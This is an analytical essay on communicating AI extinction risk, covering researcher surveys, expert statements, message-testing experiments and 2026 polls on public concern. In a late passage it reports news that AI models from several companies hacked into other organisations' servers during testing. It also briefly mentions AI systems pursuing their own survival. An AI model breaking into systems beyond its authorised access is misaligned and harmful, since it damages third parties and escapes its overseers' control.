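The 2023 CAIS statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it doesn't say how large the risk is, so people who put it at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign. The statement also can't show what share of researchers are worried, because nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign. It does show that some very prominent researchers are worried, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a list of names is better evidence of this than an anonymous survey.

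The same applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that opened with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. A later version has 1,386. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They don't estimate the risk of extinction, or ask anyone to slow down yet.

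Employees who sign a public warning about their own industry are worth listening to because they know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, and they may be taking a risk by signing. But an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, missed the email or worried about how their boss would react, and the count doesn't distinguish between these. It is therefore accurate to write that "more than 1,000 employees of AI companies" signed the warning, but not that "AI company employees believe" it.

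### Who counts as an expert

Climate scientists study whether humans are warming the planet, so they are the obvious experts on that question. AI extinction risk has no equally obvious group of experts, and Dietterich doubts that most ESPAI respondents carried out a careful risk analysis.

AI safety researchers know the arguments better. In Field's survey, 63% of all experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival, or knew little more than the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field concludes that better communication should start with explaining them. He may be right, but the causation could run the other way, since people who find the arguments weak have little reason to read more of them. People who find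 the arguments convincing are also more likely to choose a career in safety, which partly explains the median of 25% among safety leaders.

Superforecasters have the best forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Some surveys use "expert" in another sense. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes national security professionals, most of whom think the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe equals or exceeds the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. They may know a lot about policy and war but little about AI.

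The ESPAI's researchers are probably the most defensible group to cite in a public message. AI Impacts selected thousands of them for their publications, regardless of their views on extinction. The message should call them "AI researchers", since "experts" suggests that they specialise in the risk. The choice is also easier to defend because senior researchers give fairly similar answers. Among those with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, though the figure was lower, at 48%, among those with twenty years or more in their field.

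### Wordings that the data support

1. "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." This is the safest sentence about extinction, because it held for every version of the question. It is clumsy, but shortening it to "extinction" would make it wrong.

2. "Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction." The range stops a campaigner from choosing only the highest figure. It also tells listeners that about half of the researchers, or more, gave a lower number.

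3. "In a 2023 survey, 70% of AI researchers said society should give AI safety research more priority." Of the three, only this one reports how many researchers agree on a claim, so it is the closest to the climate message. An even larger share, 86%, saw at least a moderately important problem in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, but that is hard to explain in a sentence. The 70% has its own complication, since the survey defined safety research broadly enough to include making AI systems easier to interpret.

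## How the public responds to expert warnings about AI

Nobody seems to have tested any of these wordings on the public. There is no published experiment in which people learn how many AI researchers worry about extinction and then report their perceived consensus, their own beliefs, their worry and their support for policy. The available evidence covers parts of that chain, and much of it comes from polls.

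### Consensus messages about beneficial AI

The closest tests are the two preregistered experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published online in *Science Communication* in February 2026. The messages about socially beneficial AI increased support for AI research and made people more willing to raise awareness.

Both effects are indirect, so Kahan's objection to path analysis applies to them too, and preregistration doesn't resolve it. Accepting an extinction message would also be more demanding, because people would have to live with a frightening belief and perhaps support rules that slow down products they like.

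### What people think the experts believe

A consensus message can work only if there is a consensus gap to correct, and no pollster seems to have measured one for AI by asking people what share of AI researchers worry about extinction. The closest evidence is a poll of 2,064 Americans that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The poll measured whether people find these leaders sincere, but not how many researchers they think share the worry.

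In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a median of 15% for the US population, three times the AI researchers' 5%, even though the researchers' question also covered disempowerment. This is awkward for campaigners, because at least half of the public would learn from the researchers' estimate that the typical researcher is less worried than they are.

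The public's answers were spread more widely than the researchers'. The mean was 26%, the most common answer was about 1%, and around 13% of people would say exactly zero. Telling people the researchers' median might raise the estimates of those near zero while lowering everyone else's, and an experiment that reported only the average change would miss this. The estimates also appear sensitive to how the question is asked. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, which offered verbal options instead of percentages, about 66% chose "not at all likely".

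### Extinction messages that leave out consensus

Several studies have tested warnings about extinction without telling people how many experts agree. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, recruited 500 American and Dutch residents in ten groups of 50. Each group read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears or "Elon Musk LAST WARNING". *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that participants' average estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. On average, 40% of participants either moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it to the list.

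The Observatory used no control group, so some of the rise could come from people answering the same question twice, as in the 2019 climate replication, or guessing what the researcher hoped to find. It also didn't check how long the effect lasted. Still, a rise of about 7 points is big for a single article or video, and it suggests that one or two famous people can influence opinion without a consensus behind them.

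The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* tested a longer argument on a much more interested audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 could be matched between the surveys taken before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same estimate both times, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered it.

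Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to support conclusions about experts in general. The pattern among newcomers would be expected if the arguments were new to them, or if they felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people who ran and reported the survey. Support for making AI extinction risk a global priority had almost no room to rise, since 93% of the audience already agreed before the talk. Afterward, 96% did.

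*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, tested how messages about different AI risks persuade and mobilise people, using a sample of 1,063. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is a serious concern for anyone planning to campaign on extinction, though even the weakest theme can have a positive effect. The test also didn't isolate the effect of adding that most researchers, or any particular share of them, are worried.

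Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first fits poorly with the Observatory and Harvard results, in which people who heard about extinction tended to raise their estimates of the risk. But an extinction message could raise people's estimates and still fail as a campaign if they don't act on them.

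The third explanation may be getting weaker as AI becomes more familiar. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users probably differ from non-users in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

### Rejecting the comparison with other threats

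The CAIS statement could backfire by placing AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, if people find the comparison absurd and take the whole warning less seriously. In the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, an estimated 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The same organisation then asked a new sample for their reasons. In that sample 31% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their comments into themes:

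| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people in the first group objected to the comparison. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". This view is common even among people who take AI seriously. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% thought the same of AI. But people who put other priorities first made up only about 11% of the whole sample (36% of 31%), and some of them were thinking of climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

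Rethink Priorities points out that disagreement is not the same as backfire. A person can reject the ranking and remain as worried about AI as before, or become more worried. Finding out whether the comparison reduces concern would take an experiment in which some people read the statement without it. The comments also suggest a simpler improvement. Many people thought they could ignore AI because it isn't dangerous yet, so a message could explain why preparation has to start early.

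### Distrust of AI scientists

Consensus messages depend on people trusting the experts. Walter and colleagues found in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they worried about unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were less divided by party than views of climate scientists, which is an advantage for campaigners.

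This distrust would not necessarily weaken a warning. People who think AI scientists are careless may readily believe that they are building something dangerous, and may take it seriously when the scientists admit it. But those who think the scientists exaggerate for profit will dismiss the warning, like the 26% in Politico's poll who called the warnings marketing.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in company leaders, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Distrust of the industry may be one reason for that support, in which case a campaigner doesn't need people to like the messenger. It would still be sensible to separate researchers from executives in a consensus message, since the poll measured trust only in executives.

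### Distraction from present harms

Critics claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in 2025 in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which was greater to begin with.

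Later polls also suggest that people can hold both concerns. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Even after weeks of news about AI agents, 52% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so.

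The claim that extinction warnings distract from other AI harms looks wrong about the public's concerns, at least in the short run. It could still be right about politicians and journalists. A legislature that spends a month on extinction risk has less time to address discrimination by AI, and a survey experiment can't measure that effect.

### The warnings of September 2026

Researchers at AI companies issued several public warnings about AI in September 2026. Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026) covered a former Anthropic researcher's warning of catastrophe on 9 September. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over fears of runaway AI and that a colleague still there agreed with him. The next day, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted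 AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

These warnings came from a few named people, with no figure for how many of their colleagues agreed. The public also heard opposing views, because security experts told Hall that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. The month is therefore a test of prominent, disputed warnings, which may be closer to what a real campaign would face than a 97% message shown unopposed in an online survey.

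The few usable comparisons show little change in overall opinion. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in its March poll. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports the same share for early October. But the October poll covers only registered voters, and 7% of them answered "don't know", while the published May answers add up to 100% without that option. Excluding the "don't knows" would raise the October figure to 76%, so opinion may have moved by about 5 points or not at all.

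Other comparisons fail because of wording. In mid-September, 55% of Americans told CBS News and YouGov that AI companies should stop or slow development. About a week later, 77% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". That is much easier to agree with, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily show a surge of alarm. In March, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but the question didn't mention AI, so it gives no baseline for September.

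Since 2023, YouGov has asked people whether they are concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned in April of that year. The share was 43% in November, even though the CAIS statement came out between the two polls. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals took place over three years, which is far too long to attribute it to one month's warnings.

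The gap between the parties seems to have widened around September. The table combines figures from Hendrix, The Express Tribune, YouGov's May poll and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Pollster and answer | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News: use of AI is moving too quickly | 23–26 January | 64% | 54% | 10 |
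| Economist/YouGov: AI is moving too fast | 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Politico/Public First: pause development (Harris and Trump voters) | 13–15 September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| CBS News/YouGov: stop or slow development | 16–18 September | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| Economist/YouGov: AI risks are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
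| Economist/YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 2–5 October | 82% | 59% | 23 |

Some of these differences must come from the questions, since people can agree that AI is moving fast and disagree about what companies should do. But the gap grew from 9 to 23 points between the two Economist/YouGov polls on speed, which asked nearly the same thing. The warnings might have persuaded Democrats more than Republicans. President Trump also rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's call, and Democrats attacked him for it in the midterm campaign, so many people may have followed their party. If so, this is a different problem from backfire, which the larger climate experiments did not find among conservatives. Researchers controlled what people read in those experiments, and no politician responded to the message while they were under way.

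The summer's incidents make it even harder to tell whether expert warnings changed public opinion. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. News reports then covered the incidents and the warnings together. A person who became more worried in September could have been reacting to the researchers' warnings, to what the AI systems had done, or to the amount of coverage.

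Concern was also rising before any of the September warnings. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39%. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported growing concern among young adults, particularly about jobs. A poll taken in late September would probably have found more concern than one from a year earlier even without the warnings.
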